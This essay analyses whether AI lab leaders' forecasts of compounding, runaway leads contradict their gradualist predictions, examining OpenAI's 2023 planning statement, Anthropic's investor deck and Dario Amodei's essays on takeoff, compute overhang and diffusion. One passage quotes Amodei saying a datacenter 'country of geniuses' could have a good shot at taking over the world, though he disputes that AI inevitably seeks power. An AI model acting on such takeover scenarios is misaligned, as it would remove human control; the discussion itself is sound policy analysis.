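# AI lab leaders on runaway leads and gradual change

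## The two claims and what would make them conflict

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Since 2023 their leaders have made two kinds of claim about AI's future. The compounding-lead claim is that a lab ahead in AI will get further ahead because its AI speeds up its research. The gradualist forecast is that AI will affect the economy and society over years or decades, without a sudden break. In several cases the same company, or even the same person, has made both.

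In a 2023 pitch deck, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". In October 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the good that AI could do, that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and that even a very capable AI would run into physical and practical limits. Readers may well ask how a technology that these limits slow down so much could put a few companies permanently out of reach.

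### The labs and the speakers

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Amodei once worked there, and in 2021 he and a group of former colleagues founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Two of those co-founders, Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan, have also spoken at length about the pace of AI. Clark leads Anthropic's think tank, the Anthropic Institute, and Kaplan, a physicist, is the company's chief science officer.

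Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that in August 2026 Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, stepped down as its chief executive to become chair of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of its Gemini models as a senior vice president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis therefore made his statements up to that summer as head of the lab and his later ones as its chair. In a memo to staff, quoted in ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*, Pichai wrote that the new role would let Hassabis put his "full attention on actively shaping the future of AGI".

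### The terms

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do. The labs define the term differently. In a 2023 statement of its plans, OpenAI defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Amodei dislikes the term and writes of "powerful AI", which he defines in more detail as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, has every tool available to a person working at a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed.

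A forecast of what follows AGI depends on how much AGI there is on the first day, so the number of copies matters. One machine as clever as a good researcher gives a lab the equivalent of one more researcher, while a million fast ones give it more than any institute in the world employs.

Takeoff is the transition from the first AGI to far more capable systems. It is slow if it takes years and fast if it takes months or less. People who expect a fast takeoff often cite recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote in 2026 with his colleague Marina Favaro, says that full recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable" and that the company has not reached it. Recursive self-improvement can also be partial, with AI doing most of the development work while people still choose the research directions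 and judge the results.

Compute is the computing power that a lab spends on training models, running experiments and serving its users. Research compute is the part spent on training and experiments. Clark and Favaro expect that under full self-improvement, the supply of compute and the rate at which AI systems found more efficient ways to use it would set the pace of AI development, rather than people.

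Diffusion is the spread of an existing technology through firms, institutions and daily life. It can continue long after invention stops. *When AI builds itself* describes several futures, including one in which models stop improving. Anthropic expects major changes even then, because the economy is still at an early stage of adopting existing models.

### Three quantities

Much of the apparent conflict comes from treating three quantities as one: how fast a lab's research moves, how wide the gap between labs is, and how fast the world outside the labs changes.

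If a firm of architects buys software that can draw up the plans for a house in an afternoon instead of a month, the work inside the firm becomes many times faster. But the concrete still needs about four weeks to reach full strength, the planning committee still meets on its own schedule, and the plumber is still busy until spring. A house that used to take ten months now takes about nine, and people walking down the street would notice nothing. Whether the firm has pulled away from its competitors is a separate question, which depends on whether they have bought the same software.

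The arithmetic behind the nine months has a name in computing, Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. For the house, *p* is one tenth. Even if *s* is a hundred, the result is about 1.1.

The same law applies inside a lab. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If writing code had filled half of an engineer's working time, writing it eight times faster would make the whole job about 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only make it twice as fast. Anthropic found that as Claude wrote more of the code, human review became a new bottleneck. A large increase in output at one step of AI research is therefore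 weak evidence about the speed of the research as a whole, and even weaker evidence about the economy.

Research speed does not determine the gap between labs either. Suppose one lab is six months ahead of another at the pace both work today, and AI then makes both four times faster at the same time. The follower still has six months' worth of work at the old pace to do to reach the leader's earlier position, but it now finishes that work in about six weeks, so the lead in calendar time shrinks to a quarter of what it was. If only the leader speeds up, it does four years' worth of work at the old pace in the next year while the follower does one, and its lead grows from six months of work to three and a half years.

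The compounding-lead claim needs two premises. AI must speed up AI research, and the speed-up must stay, at least for a while, with the lab that has it. Evidence for the first premise doesn't settle the second, though it is often offered as if it did. Rivals may have equally good tools of their own, buy access to the leader's, or learn its methods from published papers and from staff who change employers.

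Anthropic gives examples of things that no laboratory can speed up, such as learning what a drug does to people over decades, waiting for the date when a constitution allows an election, and making an old friend. Clark and Favaro expect such bottlenecks to set the pace that most people feel, even if AI research runs as fast as the chips allow. The same text can therefore describe fast research and slower change in daily life without contradicting itself.

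The quantities can still affect each other, however. A lab pays for compute with money from customers and investors. If AI spreads slowly through the economy, the leading lab's revenue may grow slowly too, and it may be unable to buy the chips that would turn a small lead into a large one. Or a lab that advances very fast might find ways around the obstacles outside it, for example by designing better clinical trials. Anyone who predicts both a lasting lead and slow economic change should explain how the lead would last under those conditions.

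### Preference, warning and forecast

Preferences, warnings and forecasts about the future can look alike in writing. A preference describes what would be good ("slow would be safer"), a warning describes what could happen, and a forecast describes what the speaker expects to happen. Of the three, only a forecast later turns out to be right or wrong.

OpenAI's 2023 statement contains all three, a preference, a warning and a forecast, within a few paragraphs. The company wrote that a gradual transition to a world with AGI "is better than a sudden one", and that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe. Those are preferences, or judgments about safety from which a preference follows. It also warned that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could bring about major changes "surprisingly quickly". In parentheses in the same sentence, it forecast that the last part of the transition would go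 "pretty quickly", however slow the beginning. Someone who remembered only the line about safety would wrongly count OpenAI among those who predicted a slow takeoff throughout.

Anthropic's 2026 text also contains claims of different kinds. Of the futures it describes, Anthropic considers a stall in progress unlikely. It forecasts that the world is probably heading for one in which AI does much of the development and efficiency gains compound while people keep setting directions. It also warns that full recursive self-improvement is "plausible", which is a much weaker claim than the forecast. The company adds that a slowdown would probably be good if it could be made to work, and that it would expect to slow down or pause if other labs near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is a preference and a conditional promise, and Anthropic gives no odds that the condition will be met.

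Someone who gives a fast takeoff a one-in-five chance can sincerely warn of it and still forecast a slow one without contradiction. The claims conflict if the same person tells one audience that a fast takeoff is likely and another that a slow one is likely over the same years, because the two outcomes can't both be more likely than not.

### The test

Two statements contradict each other only if they are about the same quantity, period and conditions, and the speaker offers both as forecasts.

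The test requires the two claims to match in quantity, period and conditions. The quantity has to match because, as with the architects, one thing can change quickly while another changes slowly. The period has to match because a process can be slow for five years and fast in the sixth, which is roughly what OpenAI said it expected. Amodei's essay deals with the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, so his remarks about the years before then are not evidence against it. Even within the period he covers, "gradual" is relative, since he called his own predictions radical by most standards. The conditions have to match because most of these forecasts are conditional. Anthropic, for example, allows that a shortage of chips or electricity could slow everything down, and a forecast that assumes plentiful chips does not conflict with one that assumes a shortage.

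Some well-known remarks are too vague for the test. According to Pichai's memo, as quoted by ITPro, Hassabis has described humanity as standing "in the foothills of the singularity". Amodei used "singularity" for the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, which he rejected. These remarks don't show that the two men disagree, because Hassabis's phrase gives no quantity or date, and the singularity he describes could still be far off.

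By this test, the two Anthropic claims do not contradict each other as they stand. The pitch deck's claim is a forecast about the gap between companies in the rounds of model training after 2025 and 2026, while Amodei's is about what a powerful AI could do to the outside world, and how soon. The weaker tension described above remains, because a lead that nobody can close must depend on something, whether money, chips or research speed, and limits in the outside world may affect each of these.

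The test is strict about what counts as a conflict, which favours the speakers. A company can pass it every time and still give investors one picture of the future and legislators another by choosing which quantity to talk about. Logical consistency is therefore only part of the issue, and the choice of emphasis needs a separate explanation.

### The candidate explanations

Several explanations are available, and more than one may be true of the same speaker.

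The simplest explanation is that the two claims concern different quantities, so both can be true. Another is that limited computing power reconciles them. If research is held back more by a shortage of chips than of ideas, a lab that automates its researchers will speed up less than one would expect from the number of "researchers" it adds, and its lead will grow slowly or not at all. A third possibility is that the speaker changed their mind, in which case statements after a certain date should consistently express the new view. A speaker who is honestly unsure may instead describe the fast end of the range one month and the slow end the next, with hedges in both.

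The last explanation is that leaders fit their claims to their audience and incentives. A lab that needs billions of dollars has reason to tell investors that its lead will last, and a lab that fears heavy regulation or public alarm has reason to tell everyone else that change will be manageable. Amodei acknowledged a version of this problem. He said he had talked little about AI's benefits partly because companies that dwell on them can come off as propagandists. If this explanation is right, leaders' claims should vary more with their audience than with the date or the evidence.

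## OpenAI's slow-takeoff preference and Anthropic's investor pitch in 2023

In late February 2023, three months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement of its plans written by Altman. About six weeks later, TechCrunch reported on the deck that Anthropic was showing to investors. OpenAI stated a preference for a slow takeoff but never forecast one. Anthropic did make a forecast, but whether it predicted a runaway lead depends on how one reads the word "anyone" in the deck.

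### Why early and slow

In a footnote, Altman sorted possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether the takeoff after it is slow or fast. He wrote that "many of us" thought the safest combination was an early AGI with a slow takeoff. An early AGI seemed easier to coordinate on. It also seemed more likely to lead to a slow takeoff, because there would be less of a compute overhang. A slow takeoff would give people more time to learn by experiment how to make the systems safe, and to adapt to them.

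A compute overhang is a stock of existing chips that a new method could use at once. Suppose a lab discovers how to build AGI when the method needs every chip the lab can get. The lab has to wait for factories to make more chips before it can run many more copies. If the discovery comes twenty years later instead, and the price of computing has halved every two and a half years in between, the same money buys 2⁸, or 256, times as much computing. A lab that could have run a thousand copies at the earlier date can now run about a quarter of a million from the start.

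A late AGI with a slow takeoff would seem safer still, since it leaves more time before AGI and just as much after it. Altman's argument works only if the chips that accumulate during the wait make that combination unlikely. He was therefore proposing to trade years before AGI for time during the takeoff. If bringing AGI forward by six years lengthens the takeoff from one year to three, the trade improves safety only if each added year of takeoff helps more than three years of preparation.

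There is a reasonable case for a slow takeoff that starts early. During a slow takeoff, safety researchers can experiment on systems close to the dangerous ones. Legislators tend to act on problems they can already see, and most people learn what a tool can do by using it. In early 2023 there were only a handful of frontier labs, all of them Western, and most acknowledged that AI could be dangerous. An agreement among them looked easier than a later one among a larger and more varied group. Altman added that AGI seemed to need so much compute that the world would know who was building it. The case is weaker if later labs would be just as careful, or if a single discovery could cause a jump at any date.

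A slow takeoff also has the drawback of giving rivals time to catch up, so more labs would hold powerful systems at once than if one lab had jumped ahead. The slow takeoff that Altman preferred would therefore have no runaway leader.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), guessed at the reasoning behind OpenAI's position and then rejected it. His version of the compute argument is about methods more than chips. If researchers find the efficient methods now, a later AI will have few easy gains left to discover and will need more compute to improve much. Compute grows slowly and visibly, because a company that has just spent $100 million on computers needs time to gather $1 billion. If researchers don't find those methods, a moderately superhuman AI could find them itself and become far more capable on the same machines before anyone noticed.

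Alexander doubted the trade because labs that hurry now would later have to become model citizens, when the stakes are highest, and spend their lead on safety instead of on profitable products. He also pointed out that OpenAI's argument for gradual change did not support its pace. A lab that wanted society to adjust gradually would wait until people had adapted to one system before releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November and helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February, and it was planning to announce GPT-4 within months.

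### Testing the overhang argument

The size of an overhang depends less on the date than on how far chips have outpaced the methods that use them. If labs keep training the largest models they can afford, they use new chips as factories deliver them, and an AGI in 2040 need not come with a larger overhang than one in 2030. An overhang builds up if researchers stop for ten years while the factories carry on, or if everyone is waiting for one missing idea. Altman's argument is therefore a good one against pausing research while chipmaking continues, but a much weaker reason to hurry. Because chipmaking depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries, governments could slow it too, and a pause that did so would leave a smaller overhang or none.

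It is also unclear whether the overhang was small in 2023. Anthropic observed in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) that training the best systems still cost far less than scientific projects such as the Hubble Space Telescope, which left a lot of room for growth. If AGI had arrived that spring, its owner could have outbid other users for existing chips and quickly multiplied its computing power. In that respect, an earlier AGI would have had more room for a sudden jump.

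In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. Critics objected that this would enlarge a stock of chips that, by his own argument, should be small.

People who thought the plan was harmless, or even helpful, argued that an overhang consists of idle chips. If every new chip goes straight into a working AI cluster, developers learn from each increase as it comes, and capability climbs steeply but without a sudden jump. They also argued that AI chips are specialised, so a surprising new method might run badly on hardware designed for today's networks. Finally, chip factories take years to build, so any effect of the plan would be spread over years.

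The reply about idle chips is only partly right, because a chip that serves customers today can run experiments tomorrow. If a lab uses a fifth of its chips for research and the rest to serve users, it can multiply its research compute by five overnight by turning the users away. Chip specialisation offers some protection, but a lab's engineers will probably have developed its next method on those same chips. More chips may be worth having for other reasons, but they would still make any jump larger.

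In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) conceded that buying huge amounts of compute on relatively small revenue looks "weird", and explained it by a belief in "universal prosperity", which he thinks requires cheap and plentiful AI for everyone. He mentioned neither overhangs nor the speed of takeoff. Buying chips is an action, so it cannot contradict a forecast, but it does suggest that the wish for a small overhang mattered little once OpenAI had other reasons to want more compute.

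### What OpenAI preferred and what it expected

The table sorts the main sentences about pace in OpenAI's 2023 text, including the few already quoted.

| What OpenAI wrote, in brief | Kind of statement |
|---|---|
| AGI could come soon or late, and takeoff could be slow or fast | No forecast, since every outcome stays open |
| Early AGI with a slow takeoff is the safest combination | Judgment about safety, on behalf of "many of us" |
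| Earlier AGI makes a slow takeoff more likely | Conditional forecast, about the odds only |
| A gradual transition is better than a sudden one | Preference |
| Powerful AI will make progress in the world much faster | Forecast |
| Progress will probably continue beyond the first AGI, possibly at the rate of the past decade for a long time | Forecast of continued progress; the steady rate is only a possibility |
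| AGI that can speed up its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly | Warning |
| The final stages will go quickly even if the transition starts slowly | Forecast |
| A slower takeoff is easier to make safe | Judgment about safety |
| AGI projects will probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments | Forecast of a need, and in effect a proposal |

The table contains no forecast that takeoff will be slow. The closest claim is that an early AGI improves the odds of a slow takeoff, which doesn't mean OpenAI expected one. Its clearest expectations were of fast change, both in the world at large and in the last stage of the transition. OpenAI's preference therefore conflicted with its forecast. Coordination was meant to resolve the conflict, with the labs jointly slowing a takeoff that would otherwise speed up.

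Labs can only slow down together if several of them are near the front. A lab that is far ahead can slow down alone, and if it refuses, the others have little leverage. OpenAI allowed for a lead of that size, warning that an autocratic regime with "a decisive superintelligence lead" could do grievous harm. It did not estimate how likely such a lead was, explain how one would arise, or say whether a company could have one.

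Altman showed a draft to outside readers before publishing it. One reader, who expected a sharp jump in capability, replied that releasing weaker systems step by step would not smooth out the jump and would do little to slow a takeoff. The same reader agreed with the sentence about surprisingly quick change. Altman left these passages unchanged. He and the reader both thought a fast takeoff was possible and dangerous, but they disagreed about whether a lab's release policy could do much about it. If the jump comes from a system that has learned to improve itself, gradual release can make people readier for it, but their experience with earlier chatbots will not slow it down.

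The reader also objected to OpenAI's plan to share access to AGI widely, arguing that even early AGI systems could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Wide access would therefore be reckless until that danger had passed. Altman's text makes more sense if the first AGI is weaker than that and is one more point on what he called a continuum of intelligence.

### The promise to stop competing

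In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it feared that the late stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would vary from case to case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within the next two years.

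The promise assumes that outsiders can see, up to two years in advance, that a project will probably succeed. It also assumes that the project is ahead but can still be caught. A lab that nobody could catch would have little reason to cut corners, and OpenAI's withdrawal would not reduce the pressure on it. Finally, the promise assumes that there is only one such project. If three labs each had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI could not tell from the clause which to help.

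In 2018, OpenAI pictured a lead that came late and was visible and fairly small. This picture doesn't fit a lead that grows by itself for years before AGI, but it could fit a runaway lead afterwards, because how careful the first project is matters most if that project shapes everything that follows.

Experience up to 2023 supported the view that leads are small. Alexander noted that OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind, and that Google, Facebook and Anthropic all had language models comparable to OpenAI's within a few months. After OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E, little-known start-ups followed with Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. He thought this research had moved everyone forward together without giving anyone a commanding lead. These cases can't rule out a later lead from automated research, since none of these labs had automated its research yet.

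Alexander welcomed the Charter's promise but asked who would decide whether a rival had a better-than-even chance, what counted as AGI and which projects were aligned in their values. The definition of AGI alone is open to interpretation. The Charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a different threshold from the "generally smarter than humans" of 2023. By then OpenAI was also describing the promise more loosely, as one to help other organisations "to advance safety" instead of racing with them, which could mean helping only with safety research.

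When Altman restated the company's principles in April 2026, he left out the Charter's promise. He expected instead that OpenAI would at times have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". In the Euronews article *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, Desmarais (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. That may go too far, since OpenAI's Charter page still carried the clause after the new principles came out. But the newer plan is for several labs to hold back together, rather than for one to give way to another as the Charter describes.

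OpenAI's view of competition has also changed. In 2018 the company treated late-stage competition mainly as a danger. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that, from a commercial standpoint, competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

### Anthropic's deck

TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. In its pitch deck, the company described a planned "frontier model" that would take on the order of 10²⁵ operations to train, on clusters with tens of thousands of graphics chips. Anthropic wrote that such models could begin to automate large portions of the economy. It predicted that nobody would be able to catch up in later cycles with the companies that had the best models of 2025 and 2026.

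The report was probably wrong that the planned model would be several orders of magnitude larger than the biggest of the day. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, with a wide margin of error. On that estimate, Anthropic was planning to use at most about as much computing as GPT-4 had.

Nor was 10²⁵ operations a barrier to a rich competitor. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the time, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ten thousand of them, running at a third of that speed, would finish the training in

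10²⁵ / (10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 1/3) = 3 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about five weeks. If something was going to put a few companies out of reach, it would have to come from later models or from what those models made possible.

The forecast started an argument among people who follow AI safety. Some believed Amodei had assured early supporters that Anthropic would avoid getting meaningfully ahead of other labs. They argued that if he had, he could not sincerely have offered investors a lead that no one could close.

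Others saw no contradiction, because they took "anyone" to mean new entrants. Anthropic could keep pace with OpenAI, or stay slightly behind it, while both drew so far ahead that a start-up such as the French company Mistral would struggle to join them. Some markets work this way. Intel and AMD long shared the market for PC processors, and Apple and Google share the one for smartphone operating systems. A newcomer that spends $10 billion on a rival model may never earn the money back, because the leaders might respond by cutting their prices or releasing an improvement they had held back. A lab could also be far ahead in its unreleased work while selling nothing better than its rivals do.

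Critics of this reading doubted that investors would put such sums into a company committed to never offering a better product than its main competitor. But investors in AI have accepted strange terms before. OpenAI raised billions even though, as it explained in 2023, it capped its shareholders' returns and the nonprofit that governed it could cancel its obligations to them altogether.

Neither reading exactly fits the deck's wording. Anthropic wrote of "companies", so it was not forecasting a single winner. A company would belong to the leading group if it had one of the best models of 2025 and 2026, whenever it started. An established lab that fell behind in those years would be outside the group along with the start-ups, and that could happen to OpenAI as easily as to any other lab. "Anyone" therefore most naturally means any company outside the leading group, whatever its size. Read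 this way, the forecast allows several AGI projects to coexist, as long as nobody else catches up with them. The gaps between labs in 2026 are the first real evidence on whether it was right.

### The public version

A month before the press report, Anthropic had published *Core views on AI safety* for a general audience. In it, Anthropic distinguished what it hoped for from what it expected more clearly than OpenAI had. It wrote that it might prefer a transition spread over centuries instead of years or decades, but that it had to prepare for the future it anticipated. It tended to think rapid progress was more likely than not, and admitted that working on AI might have biased it.

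Anthropic also said that feedback from using advanced AI in AI research could make the transition "especially swift", and that it already saw the beginnings of this. Models that write code were making its researchers more productive. Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model uses a written list of principles to criticise and revise its own answers, was reducing the need for human feedback.

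Anthropic was more guarded about its own place in the race. It generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up the field. It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and begun to release it only when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. It also argued that serious safety research needs large models, so the most careful labs must not fall far behind. A plan to match GPT-4 fits this policy well, but a bid to become one of the companies that nobody can catch is less consistent with it, since a company that always stays a step behind will not build such a lead.

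Those intentions are in tension, but the forecasts don't contradict each other, because Anthropic forecast the pace of AI in *Core views* and the gap between companies in the deck. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up AI research, but did not claim that any lab would keep the speed-up to itself, as the compounding-lead claim requires. It warned that rapid progress might set off competitive races, which require at least two labs close enough to race. Anthropic told investors that a lead would last, but did not explain how in the passages TechCrunch quoted.

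Several mechanisms would fit the deck's claim about the lead. The best models of 2025 and 2026 might do so much of the work on their successors that other labs could not keep up. Combining the deck with *Core views* suggests this reading. Income from automation might instead pay for the next models, since Anthropic's sentence about automating the economy comes just before the one about the lead. Or the cost of each new model might rise until no newcomer was willing to compete, even if research went no faster and automation came slowly.

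How to judge Anthropic's later statements depends on which of these it had in mind. Slow diffusion would weaken a lead that depends on income from automation, but a lead that depends on faster research could still grow as long as investors kept paying for the chips.

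## Amodei on limited impact and a lasting lead, October 2024 to February 2026

In January 2025 Amodei publicly wrote that a lead in AI might last because AI can help build better AI. He was writing about countries, whereas Anthropic's pitch deck had been about companies. Three months earlier, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, he had explained at length why even very capable AI would need years to change the world. He continued to express both ideas through early 2026, sometimes in the same text.

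### Returns to intelligence

Amodei calls powerful AI a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Its millions of copies can each work on a separate problem or work together on a large one, as colleagues would. They have no bodies, but they can run laboratory equipment through a computer and tell people what to do.

To estimate how much such a country could achieve, Amodei borrowed the idea of marginal returns from economics. The marginal return to labour is the extra output a firm gets from one more worker when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from another pilot. Amodei proposed asking similarly how much greater intelligence helps with a task, and how soon. That depends on what else the task needs, and he listed five things that could limit or delay the benefit.

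One limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often have to finish one experiment before they can design the next. A cure for cancer may therefore take some minimum time, however clever the researchers are. Another limit is a shortage of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and a superintelligent physicist might do little more than get a bigger accelerator built sooner.

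Some systems are also too complex to predict. In the three-body problem, where three objects pull on each other by gravity, small errors grow exponentially. If an error grows tenfold every week, measuring the starting positions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only three weeks.

People impose limits too, through laws, habits and governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. The last limit is physics, since nothing travels faster than light and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

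Most of these limits loosen with time. Clever researchers might learn from cells in a dish what now takes a live animal, or help a government run clinical trials faster. Amodei therefore expected intelligence to be heavily limited at first and to get around more and more of these limits later, though not the laws of physics.

Amodei rejected the idea of an overnight transformation because even a country of geniuses has to wait for hardware and experiments. He also rejected the opposite view, that data and social obstacles already limit progress so tightly that more intelligence would add very little. He credited the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias with raising this as a serious concern, though he doubted that either fully believed it. He replied that he could think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress, especially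 if they could act on their conclusions.

The essay comes closest to the question of a runaway lead in a footnote, where Amodei applied the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. He thought this would probably happen but that its effect would be "smaller than you might imagine", because intelligence has diminishing returns. AI would keep getting smarter quickly, but other factors would eventually limit what it could do with its intelligence.

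### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei has worked in biology and neuroscience, and his most detailed forecast is about biology. He estimated that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring living things or intervening in them, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. One example is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

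Amodei concluded that a shortage of talent limits such discoveries more than laboratory time does. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters. Many could have been made years earlier, and most don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel. Powerful AI might therefore make them at least ten times as often, and fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years.

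Amodei did not predict a hundredfold speedup because getting a century of progress in one year would require too many things to go right the first time, from animal experiments to the design of expensive laboratories. He was open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. The shorter period is harder because some steps impose a fixed delay. By Amdahl's law, a single chain of work can go ten times faster only if no more than a tenth of its time goes on steps that nobody can hurry. Running many projects side by side partly compensates, because it produces more discoveries a year without shortening any one project.

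Amodei argued that clinical trials would be less of an obstacle for better drugs, because much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and only a large trial can tell so small a benefit from chance. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thought two months would have been enough.

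If all this went well, cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95% or more, and medicine could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease. The human lifespan might double to about 150 years, although nobody could confirm that within a decade.

This forecast is gradualist only in a loose sense. Amodei expected change over years instead of days, but he thought the pace was probably close to the most that society could absorb without extreme turbulence. He was less sure about the economy, where people impose more of the limits. He guessed that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. For the developing world as a whole, his "dream scenario" was economic growth of 20% a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He stressed that such growth would not happen by default.

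### From a temporary lead to a durable one

In the same essay, Amodei proposed a plan for keeping a lead. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. He thought democracies might be able to turn their AI superiority into "a durable advantage". The plan bases this advantage on chips, military power and allies, and does not include self-improving AI.

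In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks and seemed to have cost much less to train. Many people took this as a sign that US limits on chip exports to China had failed. That month, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that the limits mattered more than before. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to need millions of chips, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He thought several American companies would have that many chips but was unsure whether China would.

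If China got them, there would be two countries of geniuses, and Amodei feared that China would put more of its effort into military uses and pull ahead. If it didn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. He wrote that it was unclear how long this would last, but that there was "at least the possibility" that the leader could make a temporary lead durable, because AI systems can eventually help to make smarter ones.

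A chip shortage delays the follower, and the leader uses the delay to put its AI to work on AI research. By the time the follower has its first country of geniuses, the leader has a better one, which is already working on the next. The lead lasts if the leader extends it faster than its ideas reach the follower.

The rest of the essay gives reasons to think that ideas spread quickly. Amodei guessed that better methods were cutting the cost of reaching a given level of capability about fourfold a year. By his account, DeepSeek had matched American models that were seven to ten months older. At a fourfold rate, a follower that waits that long pays roughly a third to a half as much. He also expected both American and Chinese labs to adopt DeepSeek's innovations soon. He emphasized chips because they are much harder to copy. Without a gap in chips, his figures suggest a lead of months, unless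 AI researchers produce new ideas faster than rivals copy the old ones.

R1 belonged to a new type of model that learns by trial and error to reason at length before answering. Labs had so far spent little on this kind of training, so several could afford to compete. Amodei also predicted that this would end quickly as spending rose. His prediction is close to the 2023 pitch deck's claim about later rounds of training, with cost as the barrier.

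In a footnote, Amodei wrote that the aim was to deny authoritarian governments military dominance, and that everyone should share in the benefits of AI for science and medicine. On those terms, his hopes for medicine and for a lasting lead are compatible, since everyone would get the cures while one group of countries held the most powerful AI. Sharing the medical benefits without sharing the military ones may be hard in practice, because an AI that can run a biology laboratory for a hospital can probably run one for an army.

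### The feedback loop in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, Amodei turned to the dangers of the same country of geniuses and repeated his 2024 definition of powerful AI almost word for word. He assumed a decent chance that it would arrive within one to two years and a very strong chance that it would arrive within the next few. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented this as a "strong belief" that it would come within a year or two, although Amodei had given the stronger odds only for the longer period. Fortune (2026) was closer to the original, writing that powerful AI "may" come within a year or two.

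Amodei now said that AI was already helping to improve AI, by writing much of Anthropic's code and substantially speeding up work on the next models. He said the current generation of AI might be only one or two years from building its successor on its own, and he expected this feedback loop to accelerate rapidly. In 2024 he had discussed the subject only in a footnote and expected less from it than his readers might. His emphasis had clearly changed, though the two statements can both be true, since the footnote was mainly about science outside AI and also predicted that AI would keep getting smarter quickly.

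He asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as we do. He wrote that this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, but he argued against the view that AI systems will inevitably seek power. He also worried that a government could use the country of geniuses as a weapon. If only one country's military had such AI, he thought, the others would have about as much chance as mice in a war with people.

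Amodei made the compounding-lead claim most directly here. He argued that because each generation of AI can help design and train the next, there was a risk of "a runaway advantage", in which the leader might be able to extend its lead and others might find it hard to catch up. He concluded that an authoritarian country must not be the first to start this loop.

In the same essay, Amodei argued that nobody could stop the technology, partly because if one company did not build it, others would do so "nearly as fast". This implies that the gaps between companies are small, which seems to conflict with the warning of a runaway advantage. Both can hold if the gaps are small now and the runaway begins once AI can build its successor unaided.

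Amodei also raised his economic forecasts. He wrote that sustained growth of 10 to 20% a year might be possible and credited the figure to *Machines of Loving Grace*, but that essay gave 20% only as a dream for the developing world. Growth in that range across the whole economy would double output every four to seven years, which is a much bolder claim about rich countries than anything he wrote in 2024.

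On jobs, he repeated a 2025 prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He acknowledged that this seemed slow given his forecast of AI more capable than everyone within one or two years, but said a technology's effects can come a few years after the technology itself. He thought slow diffusion "merely" buys time. If large firms were slow to adopt AI, he said, start-ups would help them adopt it or take their customers.

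### Diffusion and the bill for compute

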